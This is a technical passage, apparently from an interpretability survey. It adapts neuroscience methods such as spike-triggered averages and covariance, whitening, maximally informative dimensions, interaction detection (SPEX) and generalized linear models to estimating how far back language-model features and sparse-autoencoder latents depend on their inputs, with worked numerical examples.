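Because of the threshold, a motif matrix resembles the top-activating excerpts in the pipeline for language models. Both are built only from strong responses, without accounting for differences among them. But the matrix weights every position in the window equally, so a nucleotide that matters several steps before the end shows up as clearly as one at the end. Genomics researchers can also check the matrices against databases of DNA patterns to which known proteins bind, as *DeepCpG* does, while text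 has no such outside check.

### How correlated inputs create false weights

Natural sequences are not independent draws, and correlations between neighbouring inputs can make a feature seem to depend on inputs that it never uses. Take the linear feature $h_t = x_{t-1}$, which depends only on the input at lag 1. Suppose that the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, that neighbours correlate at 0.8, and that the correlation between inputs $d$ steps apart is $0.8^d$. In its covariance form, the STA at lag $\tau$ is

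$$c_\tau = \mathbb{E}[x_{t-\tau}\, x_{t-1}] = 0.8^{|\tau - 1|}.$$

| Lag | True weight | STA | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The inputs at lags 2 and 3 have false weights of 0.8 and 0.64 only because they are correlated with the input at lag 1. The current input also has a false weight. Anyone who estimated the integration window from this STA by counting weights above 0.1 would conclude that it extends to lag 11.

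The same thing happens with tokens. Suppose a feature is active on "York" whatever comes before it, and "York" makes up one token in 10,000 overall but one in 50 after "New". The table then has an entry of about 0.02 for "New" at lag 1, which is 200 times the feature's mean activation, even though replacing "New" with another word would not change the feature's activation on "York".

### What whitening repairs

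Whitening removes these false weights by taking the correlations of the inputs into account. If the covariance matrix of the inputs is $C$ instead of $\sigma^2 I$, Stein's lemma for Gaussian inputs becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[s\, f(k \cdot s)] = \mathbb{E}[f'(g)]\; C k.$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives back the kernel times a constant. In the example above, this amounts to subtracting from each value what its neighbours predict. For lags inside the window, the whitened weight is

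$$\frac{1.64\, c_\tau - 0.8\,(c_{\tau-1} + c_{\tau+1})}{0.36}.$$

At lag 2, this is $(1.64 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 1.64)/0.36 = 0$, and at lag 1 it is $(1.64 - 0.8 \times 1.6)/0.36 = 1$.

Whitening is equivalent to an ordinary linear regression of the activation on the inputs. Schwartz and colleagues call it surprising that linear regression works even though the LN model is nonlinear. It requires the inputs to have an elliptical distribution, which is a stretched or squeezed spherical distribution. *Synchronized amplification of local information transmission by peripheral retinal input* uses a correction of this kind for pink noise, a flickering stimulus in which slow changes are stronger than fast ones.

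The correction makes some estimates less precise. In a long window of the example inputs, slow, steady patterns have a variance of up to 9, while patterns that alternate from step to step have a variance as low as 1/9. Whitening magnifies the weak patterns along with any random error in them. As a result, the weight for the fastest pattern is about nine times as uncertain as the weight for the slowest.

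A more serious limit is that whitening corrects only for correlations. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) point out in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* that natural stimuli are typically correlated and spherically asymmetric, with intensities unevenly spread around their mean. If the feature has a nonlinear curve $f$, an input distribution without spherical symmetry can bias the estimate even when the inputs are uncorrelated.

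For example, let two independent inputs each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. They are already white, so whitening changes nothing. Give the feature a kernel of $(2, 1)$ and let it respond with 1 if the weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The possible sums are 3, 1, $-1$ and $-3$, and only the inputs $(+1, +1)$ and $(+1, -1)$ produce a response. Their average is $(1, 0)$, which omits the kernel's weight on the second input.

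With a ReLU instead of the step, the responses to those two inputs are 3 and 1, and the weighted sum is $(4, 2)$, which has the correct ratio. Chichilnisky notes this exception for linear and half-rectified responses to binary noise. It holds because a ReLU is half a linear function plus half an absolute value, and the absolute value's contributions cancel when $s$ and $-s$ are equally likely. The exception is of limited use for SAE latents because most have a bias that shifts the ReLU's threshold. Tokens also lack the required symmetry, which is why the York feature gave such unequal entries even with independent tokens.

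### White noise in artificial networks

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. They ran one million random patterns through convolutional networks and averaged the patterns, weighting each by a unit's response. In the first layer, the averages matched the trained weights, both in a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and in one trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In the CIFAR-10 network, they had to replace the ReLUs with a smoother activation function because some units otherwise produced no usable filter. A first-layer unit is an LN model over a small patch of the image, so the match confirms that the method works but reveals little about the network.

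Borji and Lin also averaged the noise images that the MNIST network assigned to each digit. A person can recognise most of the resulting templates, and those for the digits 0 to 7 are easy to recognise. To measure how much the templates capture, they classified each real digit by choosing the template that had the largest dot product with its image. This was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% by chance and 99.2% for the network.

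Even for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, the templates reached only 47.6%, while the model's actual weights reached 83.8% when used in the same way. One probable reason is that the model picks the highest-scoring of ten digits, so a digit's template mixes that digit's weights with those of other digits.

For a recurrent network, the templates did not look like digits, and the network classified no noise images as a 1. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features as human vision does. But the logistic regression templates were also unrecognisable, and they classified digits better than the convolutional network's templates did, so whether a template looks meaningful to a person is a poor guide to how well it describes the model.

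The method had a different problem on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With the network ResNet152, one million noise images never triggered 564 of the categories. The average for those categories is zero divided by zero, so it is undefined. Instead of white noise, Borji and Lin used noise with some of the structure of CIFAR-10 photographs. It was 32 pixels wide, while the network had trained on images 224 pixels wide. The difference in size may explain some of the gaps, but noise of the right size might still never resemble some categories, such as a particular breed of dog.

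### Random or natural input

Anyone who measures an STA on a language model faces the same choice. Random tokens keep the mathematics simple, but the model was not trained on such text, and many features may never activate. *Massive experimental quantification allows interpretable deep learning of protein aggregation* describes the difficulty for random protein sequences. Proteins are built from 20 amino acids, so a given pattern of three has a 1 in 8,000 chance of appearing at any position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, the chance for a given three-token phrase is 1 in 125 trillion. Drawing tokens at their natural frequencies would help with phrases made of common words, but a feature for a particular legal formula would still almost never activate.

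A kernel measured with random input may also fail to describe what the feature does on ordinary input. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision and low noise in V1 neurons* tested this in the visual cortex. A linear kernel measured with dense noise predicted a cell's voltage with an average peak correlation of 0.63 when the stimulus was noise, but only 0.35 for natural images that moved as if the eye were scanning them. The correlation was 0.36 for an artificial stimulus with the same kind of movement, so natural content alone does not explain the drop. Similar caution applies to transformers, because their attention weights depend on content and may behave differently on a string of unrelated words.

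Natural text produces the feature activations of interest, but its correlations produce false entries in the table. Whitening the full table is infeasible because 50,000 tokens and 100 lags give 5 million input dimensions, and the covariance matrix would have 25 trillion entries. With 768-dimensional token vectors, the matrix has about 5.9 billion entries and takes up 24 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. That is manageable, but the result would still have the biases caused by asymmetric inputs.

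An uncorrected table from natural text can still be used to predict activations on similar text. For example, the entry for "New" correctly shows that a York feature is likely to be active one token later. But the table doesn't show whether replacing "New" would change that feature's activation.

Several approaches compromise between noise and natural inputs. Borji and Lin gave their noise some of the structure of real images, which raised the accuracy of the MNIST templates from 25.8% to 35.5% but lowered that of the CIFAR-10 templates from 23.7% to 21.7%. Schwartz and colleagues recommend measuring the same neuron with both kinds of input and treating any disagreement as a sign of bias or of a wrong model. They also describe methods that search for the filter whose output carries the most information about the response. These methods place almost no restriction on the inputs, but they need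 more computation and can fail to find the best filter. For language models, one can also remove tokens at random from natural passages and fit a regression to the resulting activations. This keeps much of the natural context while making the removals independent.

### Averages over words, sentences and paragraphs

The inputs in an STA can be larger than a single token. Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, computed STAs at several levels of a toy language at once. The language has nine letters. Three letters make a word, three words a sentence, three sentences a paragraph and three paragraphs a complete sequence of 81 letters. At each level, the first two items in a group determine the third, but neither does so alone.

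The researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network called SITHCon to tell nine such sequences apart. Each layer keeps a record of its past inputs at the same 50 timescales, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 81 steps. For each unit, they asked which letter, word, sentence and paragraph went with a high activation.

Units in the first layer were selective only for letters. A typical unit in the fourth layer had one broad band of high values at the paragraph level. At the sentence level the band separated into three, one for each sentence in the paragraph, and at the word level into nine. This structure would have been hard to see in an STA over letters alone.

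In a separate experiment, Sarkar and Howard measured how much context each layer uses. They shuffled the input in blocks of various sizes, put the resulting activations back in the original order and compared them with the activations for unshuffled input. They took the block size at which the similarity fell to half as the layer's window. It grew from about $3^{0.2}$ (1.2) symbols in the first layer to about $3^{4.3}$ (113) in the fourth. The largest value exceeds the 81 symbols of a training sequence, which is possible because they tested nine sequences in a row and interpolated between block sizes of 81 and 243.

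Sarkar and Howard removed the ReLU and the linear projection that normally end each SITHCon layer, to make the network easier to compare with the recurrent networks in the same study. They argue that the STA is "particularly valid" for this simplified network because its responses have a direct linear interpretation. For an exactly linear feature, the average of input times activation equals $Ck$ whatever the distribution of the inputs, so the inputs need not be spherically symmetric. This matters for a language with fixed rules, whose inputs are far from symmetric. Removing the ReLU brings the units closer to meeting the conditions for an STA, but they do not fully meet them because each layer still takes the maximum across its timescales, which is a nonlinear operation.

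The rules of the language also make the nested bands ambiguous. Suppose a unit identifies a sequence from its first two paragraphs and ignores the third. Those two paragraphs determine the third, so the third would accompany every strong activation and appear in the STA anyway. Whitening would not remove it, because whitening corrects for correlations between pairs of inputs, and here only the first two paragraphs together predict the third. The shuffling experiment shows that the fourth layer depends on long stretches of context, but it measures the layer as a whole. Testing whether a single unit uses the third paragraph would require replacing that paragraph with one that breaks the rules of the language and checking whether the unit's activation changes.

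## Spike-triggered covariance and features that depend on combinations

Spike-triggered covariance (STC) measures how the inputs vary, and how they vary together, when a feature is active. It can detect many features that the STA misses, such as one that is active when a word repeats. According to *Features and dimensions*, a paper on motion vision in flies, Bryant and Segundo were the first to consider such covariances, in a study of neurons' responses to injected currents.

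### The procedure

As before, $s_t$ is the vector of inputs at all lags, $r_t$ is the activation and $a$ is the STA. The spike-triggered covariance is

$$C_r = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,(s_t - a)(s_t - a)^\top}{\sum_t r_t}.$$

Each entry is the covariance between two inputs, weighted by the activation as in the STA. Here too, the activations should not be negative.

The next step is to compare $C_r$ with the covariance of all inputs. Suppose the inputs are white with variance 1, after whitening if necessary. Each eigenvector of $C_r$ is a pattern of weights over the lags, and its eigenvalue is the variance along that pattern. With Gaussian inputs, patterns that the feature ignores have an eigenvalue of 1. An eigenvalue above 1 means the feature tends to be active when the pattern is strong with either sign, and an eigenvalue below 1 means a strong pattern of either sign suppresses the feature.

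With finite data, the eigenvalues vary around 1 by chance. To decide which ones matter, Schwartz and colleagues shift the series of responses by a random amount relative to the inputs and recompute the eigenvalues. They repeat this 1,000 times to find the ranges of the largest and smallest eigenvalues expected by chance. If a real eigenvalue falls outside its range, they keep its eigenvector, remove that direction from the inputs and repeat the test on the rest. Shifting the series preserves its bursts, which matters for features that stay active for several tokens in a row.

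The test can miss real structure when the inputs are strongly correlated. In a simulation in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*, a model neuron depended on one pattern. Its spikes contained enough information to detect that pattern, but no eigenvalue was significant.

In *Selectivity for Multiple Stimulus Features in Retinal Ganglion Cells*, Fairhall, Burlingame and colleagues (2006) applied STC to purely temporal inputs. They recorded 59 cells from salamander retinas under a randomly flickering light and analysed the 100 light levels before each spike. Individual cells were sensitive to at least two temporal patterns and sometimes as many as six. Models built from these patterns accounted for 80–100% of the information in the cells' spikes.

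### A squared filter

The feature $r = (k \cdot x)^2$ shows how STC can succeed where the STA fails. Let $k$ have length 1 and let the inputs be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $g = k \cdot x$ is also a standard normal variable, and the mean activation is $\mathbb{E}[g^2] = 1$. The STA is zero, as for any symmetric curve. The variance along $k$ is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2 \cdot g^2]}{\mathbb{E}[g^2]} = \frac{3}{1} = 3.$$

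Along any direction $u$ perpendicular to $k$, the input $u \cdot x$ is independent of $g$, so its variance is still 1. STC therefore has one eigenvalue of 3, with $k$ as its eigenvector, and its other eigenvalues are all 1. It can't determine the sign of $k$, since $k$ and $-k$ define the same feature.

### Two inputs that match

Suppose each input in a sequence is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others. A feature has activation 1 when the inputs at lags 1 and 3 match, and 0 otherwise.

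| Lag 1 | Lag 3 | Activation | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the two rows where the feature is active, each input is $+1$ once and $-1$ once, so every entry of the STA is zero. But the product of the two inputs is 1 in both rows. The part of $C_r$ for lags 1 and 3 is therefore

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

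which has eigenvalues of 2 and 0. The eigenvalue of 2 belongs to the sum of the two inputs, divided by $\sqrt 2$ to give the weights a length of 1. The eigenvalue of 0 belongs to the difference, which is always zero when the feature is active. All other eigenvalues are 1, so STC correctly identifies lags 1 and 3.

However, spike-triggered covariance overstates the number of filters. For these inputs, the feature equals $\big((x_{t-1} + x_{t-3})/2\big)^2$, so one filter, the sum, is enough to compute it. The variance along the difference $x_{t-1} - x_{t-3}$ also changes because every input squares to 1, so the difference must be small whenever the sum is large. With Gaussian inputs, the same squared sum would change only the variance along the sum.

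### Parity defeats both methods

Now let the feature be active when the product of the inputs at lags 1, 2 and 3 is $+1$. Four of the eight possible combinations activate it: $(+,+,+)$, $(+,-,-)$, $(-,+,-)$ and $(-,-,+)$. At each lag, two of the four have $+1$ and two have $-1$, so the STA is zero. Any two of the inputs match in two combinations and differ in the other two, so their covariance is also zero. All eigenvalues are 1, as they would be for a feature that did not depend on its inputs, even though these three inputs fully determine the activation.

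The average product of three inputs would reveal the dependence, but 100 lags give 161,700 such products to check, and none of them would reveal a four-way parity feature. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a response can leave both the mean and the variance unchanged, but say that most known nonlinearities in neurons change at least one.

The exact cancellation also requires balanced inputs, which text rarely has. Suppose a feature is active when an odd number of the last three tokens are quotation marks, and each token is a quotation mark 1% of the time. Its mean activation is about 0.03, but it rises to 0.98 given a quotation mark at any one of the three positions. The additive table would show this clearly. Parity is harder to detect when a researcher balances the inputs deliberately, for example by removing half of the tokens at random.

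### Why single eigenvectors can mislead

STC returns the subspace spanned by the significant eigenvectors, but the individual eigenvectors need not correspond to separate parts of the feature. Take $r = x_{t-1}^2 + x_{t-5}^2$ with independent standard normal inputs. The variance weighted by $r$ is 2 along each of the two lags and 1 elsewhere. Because the two largest eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane of those lags are valid eigenvectors, and sampling noise determines which pair the computation returns. It could return the sum and difference of the two inputs, which would make the feature look as if it compared them.

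Adding up each lag's squared weights across all the significant eigenvectors avoids this problem. In the example, the total is 1 for lags 1 and 5 and 0 for every other lag, whichever pair the computation returns. The subspace therefore gives a usable estimate of the integration window even when the individual eigenvectors have no clear meaning.

Even when the eigenvalues are unequal, the eigenvectors may not match a network's individual filters, because eigenvectors are always perpendicular and the filters may not be. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron that adds the half-squared outputs of two filters. The STA was again a blend of the filters, and the significant eigenvector was perpendicular to it. Neither matched an actual filter, but together they spanned the same plane as the two filters. Schwartz and colleagues also note that a neuron that cannot fire again immediately after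 a spike can produce suppressive patterns that reflect this pause. A recurrent unit that resets after activating could have a similar effect.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Spherical symmetry of the inputs is enough for the STA, but the usual guarantee for STC requires Gaussian inputs. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, explain the difference geometrically. If all input vectors have the same length, a large component in one direction leaves less for the others, so the variance also changes along directions that don't affect the feature.

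For example, suppose the squared filter has four inputs whose vector always has length 2 and is equally likely to point in any direction. The eigenvalues are then 2 along $k$ and ⅔ along the other three directions. Comparing these with 1 would wrongly suggest three suppressive patterns. Samengo and Gollisch show that with any spherical distribution, all irrelevant directions shift by the same amount, so one can look for eigenvalues that differ from this common level.

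Binary inputs are not spherical and can create more misleading patterns. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with two suppressive filters. When the inputs were binary, they found four significantly low eigenvalues, two of which were artefacts. They removed the artefacts by rescaling the inputs to have the same covariance at every output level of the STA filter, but they call this only a partial correction and know of no general one.

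### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, avoid the problem by replacing variance with information. Their method, maximally informative dimensions, tries out a direction $v$ and computes $y = s_t \cdot v$ for every input. It then compares how often each value of $y$ occurs overall with how often it occurs when the neuron spikes:

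$$I(v) = \sum_y P_v(y \mid \text{spike}) \log_2 \frac{P_v(y \mid \text{spike})}{P_v(y)}.$$

If $v$ is unrelated to the response and the inputs are independent, the two distributions are the same and $I(v)$ is zero. The algorithm adjusts $v$ to maximize $I(v)$. If the best single direction does not capture all the information in a spike, the algorithm searches for two directions together, and so on. For a graded activation, one can weight each input by the activation instead of counting spikes.

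Sharpee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated visual neuron that received patches of natural photographs. The whitened STA had an overlap of only 0.14 with the true filter, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, even though they had removed all sampling noise from the STA. The most informative direction, estimated from about 50,000 spikes, had an overlap of 0.92. In another simulation, the inputs had 500 dimensions and came from recordings of English and Russian prose. The STAs for the two languages differed from each other and from the true filter, while the most informative directions were nearly identical.

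The main drawback is the computation the search requires. There is no formula for the best direction, so the algorithm improves its estimate step by step, sometimes accepting a worse direction to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. Each step needs a new pass over the data. Searching for two directions required a cooling schedule about ten times slower than searching for one, and estimating distributions over many directions quickly becomes impractical.

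The data requirements are easier to meet. Sharpee and colleagues estimate that the overlap is roughly $1 - D/(2N)$ for $D$ input dimensions and $N$ spikes. For the 76,800-dimensional language example, estimating a single direction with an overlap of 0.95 would take about 768,000 activations, or 7.7 billion tokens for a latent that is active on one token in 10,000.

In principle, the method can also detect parity. In the three-input example, the sum of the inputs is 3 or $-1$ when the feature is active and 1 or $-3$ when it is not, so the projection onto $(1, 1, 1)$ determines whether the feature is active. A search for this direction has little guidance, because any direction that omits one of the three inputs carries no information about the feature. The weights are also ambiguous, because the direction $(4, 2, 1)$ gives each combination of inputs its own value and is equally informative.

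### Few uses in trained networks

STC has rarely been applied to artificial networks. Richert, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used it in *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* on a model of the visual cortex that learned from nature documentaries by predicting its own next responses. They presented 500,000 random colour frames of 10 by 10 pixels to units meant to resemble complex cells, neurons that respond to an edge regardless of its exact position. All four example units had several excitatory and several suppressive patterns, as complex cells do. Some of the suppressive patterns could be artefacts, because colour values are bounded and therefore not exactly Gaussian.

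That network has recurrent connections, but the analysis covered only patterns within single frames, not across time. Borji and Lin define STC but leave its use to future work. Applications of STC to trained sequence models are hard to find, and there seem to be none to transformer language models. STC's record in neuroscience is therefore only indirect evidence that it would work on language model features.

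### The cost of pairs in language

The size of the vocabulary is one obstacle. With 50,000 tokens and 100 lags, the additive table has 5 million terms. Including pairs would add about $1.25 \times 10^{13}$ more, which would take up 50 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Even a billion tokens of text would provide less than one example per pair on average, and fewer still at positions where the feature is active.

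Grouping the vocabulary into 50 clusters would reduce the model to 5,000 additive terms and about 12 million pair terms, but it would make a feature that responds to repeated words indistinguishable from one that responds to two words of the same kind. Replacing tokens with 768-dimensional embedding vectors preserves more of these distinctions and leaves 76,800 dimensions, but the feature may still depend on many of them.

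Suppose a feature is active when the tokens at lags 1 and 3 match, and tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. After whitening, STC has 49,999 eigenvalues of 2 and 49,999 of 0, because every distinction between tokens matters. With embeddings that vary in all 768 dimensions, there are 768 of each. A list of eigenvectors is then of little help. The matrix itself is easier to read, because its only unusual entries link lag 1 to lag 3.

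### Sparse interactions among tokens

Another remedy is to assume that only a few combinations matter in any given passage. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this assumption to find interactions among the inputs of a language model. They mask different subsets of the words or sentences in one prompt and record how a single number computed from the model's output changes. If $S$ is the set of inputs that remain, one can write that number as

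$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T),$$

where $T$ runs over all subsets of the inputs and $|S \cap T|$ is the number of inputs in $T$ that remain. Each coefficient $F(T)$ measures an interaction among the inputs in $T$.

The same formula works if $f$ is a feature's activation at one position. For example, suppose that in the phrase "New York", masking "New" makes the York feature active and masking "York" makes it inactive. The coefficients are ¼ for the empty set, $-$¼ for "York", ¼ for "New" and $-$¼ for the pair. The two words have coefficients of equal size, whereas their entries in the additive table differ in size. A three-way parity feature has only one nonzero coefficient besides the constant.

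With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ coefficients, so SPEX chooses masks that add them together in 256 groups instead of computing them one by one. If a group contains only one large coefficient, changing the masks in a planned way flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies the inputs involved. The patterns come from an error-correcting code designed to tolerate noise. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks for more, using three different groupings in all.

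Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20 inputs, while SPEX scales to about 1,000. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with the classifier DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On long inputs, it predicted the effect of random masks up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", it identified "never fails" as a combination, while the other methods gave each word a positive score. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

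SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and it needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold. It fits gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, to the model's outputs for random masks, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the trees' accuracy on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Across four datasets, the method predicted masked outputs about 15–25% better than a regression on single inputs.

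ProxySPEX's saving depends on strong interactions having subsets that are also strong. For each of the strongest interactions, Butler and colleagues removed one input at a time and checked whether the smaller set was also among the strongest. On 20 samples from each of two tasks, it was more than 80% of the time. Three-way parity is an exception because it has a coefficient for all three inputs together but none for smaller subsets. ProxySPEX uses decision trees, which choose one split at a time, and no first split improves the prediction of a parity feature. It could therefore easily miss an interaction that SPEX represents with a single coefficient.

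More recent work also suggests that interactions are sparse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3–5% of interactions reproduce a model's outputs on masked prompts with minimal error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) pooled interactions from 20 random inputs for each combination of model and dataset and found most were close to zero.

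Modeling interactions is not always worth the extra computation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for mathematics. A method that ignores interactions searched all 1,024 heads with 300 evaluations and performed about as well as ProxySPEX, which models them, did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. However, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original evaluation budget, and combinations of heads may matter less than combinations of words.

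These studies explain model outputs or components, so whether the activations of individual latents are equally sparse in their inputs remains to be tested. The coefficients also describe only one passage at a time, so estimating a temporal receptive field would require repeating the procedure at many activations and grouping the interactions by lag. At about 2,000 runs per 100-token passage, 100 activations would take about 200,000 runs. But each run yields the values of all latents, so the same runs can be used for every latent active at the chosen position.

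## Generalized linear models and surrogate regressions

Triggered averages and covariances describe the inputs that accompany a response. A generalized linear model (GLM) predicts the response, using a weight for each input. It can also include earlier responses of the same neuron and its neighbours. Neuroscientists needed these extra terms because a neuron's spikes affect when it can spike again.

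### How earlier spikes distort the average

*What causes a neuron to spike?* (Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, 2003) demonstrated the problem on the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest model neuron with dynamics. Its voltage accumulates incoming current and leaks away, with a time constant of 10 milliseconds in the paper's simulation. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets to zero. The true kernel is therefore a known exponential, so estimates are easy to check.

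Even with white-noise input, the STA was not exponential and decayed at the wrong rate. One reason is the reset, which erases the effect of any current that arrived before the previous spike. A spike that comes 8 milliseconds after the previous one depends on an exponential cut off at 8 milliseconds, and a spike that comes after 20 milliseconds depends on one cut off at 20 milliseconds. The STA combines all these truncated kernels. STC did no better, since the number of significant eigenvectors kept growing as the simulation produced more spikes, and none of them was the exponential.

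Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall then kept only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence. This introduced a new bias, because the current during the silence could not have been strong enough to cause a spike. Most of the resulting eigenvectors stretched across the whole silent period, but two were concentrated just before the spike. One was the exponential kernel, and the other reflected the requirement that the voltage cross the threshold from below.

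The same mechanism can look like adaptation. Changing the noise variance changes the intervals between spikes, which changes the mix of truncated kernels in the STA, even though the neuron's kernel and threshold stay the same. Similarly, a recurrent unit that resets could have different STAs on two collections of text even if it responds to both by the same rules.

### The model and its likelihood

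A GLM keeps every spike and estimates the influence of earlier ones, whereas keeping only isolated spikes discards much of the data. *A Point Process Framework for Relating Neural Spiking Activity to Spiking History* (Truccolo, Eden and colleagues, 2005) sets out the general method and applies it to a monkey's motor cortex. *Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population* (Pillow, Shlens and colleagues, 2008) fits such a model to 27 output cells, all the cells of two types in a patch of macaque retina.

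Let $y_t$ be the number of spikes in time bin $t$ and $y^{(i)}_t$ the number from neighbour $i$. The model's spike rate is

$$\lambda_t = \exp\Big(\mu + \sum_{\tau \ge 0} k_\tau \cdot x_{t-\tau} + \sum_{\tau \ge 1} g_\tau\, y_{t-\tau} + \sum_i \sum_{\tau \ge 1} c_{i,\tau}\, y^{(i)}_{t-\tau}\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ sets the baseline rate, $k$ is the input kernel, $g$ is the history kernel and $c_i$ is the coupling kernel for neighbour $i$. A negative $g$ at short lags represents the pause after a spike. Each term multiplies the rate because of the exponential. In one of the retinal cells, a spike in a neighbour of the same type briefly tripled the firing rate.

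If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\Delta\lambda_t$, where $\Delta$ is the width of a bin, the log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big( y_t \log \lambda_t - \Delta\, \lambda_t \big).$$

We can collect all the weights in a vector $\theta$ and the values they multiply in a vector $u_t$, so that $\log \lambda_t = \theta \cdot u_t$. The first term of the log-likelihood is then linear in $\theta$, and the second subtracts an exponential, which is convex, so the log-likelihood is concave. Its matrix of second derivatives, $-\Delta \sum_t \lambda_t u_t u_t^\top$, is negative semidefinite. An algorithm that climbs the log-likelihood therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

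Truccolo and colleagues note that the maximum of the likelihood is unique if it exists. With text, it may not exist, because if some token never occurs before an activation, the likelihood keeps rising as that token's weight falls towards minus infinity. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

Setting the first derivatives to zero gives $\sum_t y_t u_t = \Delta \sum_t \lambda_t u_t$. The left side is the STA before division by the number of spikes, so the fitted model reproduces the STA of the data. But the fit chooses the weights jointly, which accounts for correlations between inputs. If the exponential is the correct nonlinearity, the inputs also need not be spherically symmetric. For example, suppose a feature equals $\exp(2x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is $+1$ or $-1$. Its STA is $(\tanh 2, \tanh 1) \approx (0.96, 0.76)$, which makes the inputs look almost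 equally important. Maximising $\mathcal{L}$ with the graded activation in place of $y_t$ recovers the true weights, 2 and 1.

### Keeping long kernels estimable

The input kernel for each retinal cell covered 25 pixels and 30 time bins, which would need 750 weights. Pillow and colleagues reduced these to 70 by making the kernel a sum of two separable parts, each with 25 numbers for space and 10 for time. They built the temporal profiles from smooth bumps, such as

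$$b_j(\tau) = \tfrac12 \cos\big(a \log(\tau + c) - \phi_j\big) + \tfrac12,$$

which apply only within half a cycle on either side of the peak and are zero elsewhere. The constants $a$ and $c$ set the spacing, and $\phi_j$ sets the position of bump $j$. Because of the logarithm, the bumps are narrow at short lags and wide at long ones. Ten were enough for a history kernel and four for a coupling kernel.

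In the earlier language example, replacing the 100 separate lags with ten bumps would reduce the 76,800 weights to 7,680, and using a sum of two separable parts would reduce them further to 1,556. Two parts can also represent the York feature, which a single separable kernel cannot, provided the first bumps are narrow enough to distinguish lag 0 from lag 1. The wide bumps at long lags are less precise. They suit a feature that accumulates legal vocabulary, but they would spread a dependence on the token exactly 57 positions back over dozens of lags.

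The team added a penalty that removes a neighbour's whole coupling kernel unless the kernel improves the fit enough. Of the 702 possible kernels, 243 remained, mostly between adjacent cells. The penalty is convex, so the problem still has no local maxima below the global one.

### Activations without noise

A neuron responds differently each time it receives the same stimulus, so physiologists repeat the stimulus to learn how much of the response any model could predict. Pillow and colleagues showed one ten-second stimulus 200 times. With or without coupling, the model captured 80–95% of the variance in the average response for 26 of the 27 cells. Because neighbouring cells share noise, coupling helped on single trials only, where it provided 8% more information per spike.

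A network gives the same activation every time it processes the same text, apart from rounding, so repeating a text adds no information and there is no shared noise for coupling terms to capture. There is also no noise ceiling, so if a regression with ample data explains 60% of the variance, the other 40% comes from structure that the regression lacks, such as a longer lag, an interaction or a different output curve. The standard errors that GLM software reports do not apply because they assume Poisson noise. Refitting the model on random resamples of whole passages gives a better idea of how much the weights depend on the choice of text.

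Sparse features also need a different response model. An SAE latent is exactly zero at most positions, whereas an exponential never reaches zero. One option is to model separately whether the latent is active and how strongly:

$$P(h_t > 0) = \sigma\Big(a + \sum_\tau \alpha_\tau(x_{t-\tau})\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}[h_t \mid h_t > 0] = \exp\Big(b + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau(x_{t-\tau})\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\alpha_\tau(v)$ and $\beta_\tau(v)$ are the weights for token $v$ at lag $\tau$. The product of the two predictions is the expected activation. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "court" but responds more strongly after a page of legal language. The weights $\alpha$ then matter only at lag 0, while $\beta$ extends over hundreds of tokens, a difference that a single kernel would obscure.

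The logistic part also lets one fit rare latents with less computation, by keeping every active position but only a random 1 in 1,000 of the inactive positions. If the logistic model is correct, this sampling leaves the token weights unchanged on average and raises the constant $a$ by $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$, which one subtracts after fitting. For a latent active on one token in 10,000, a billion tokens of text would shrink to about 1.1 million examples.

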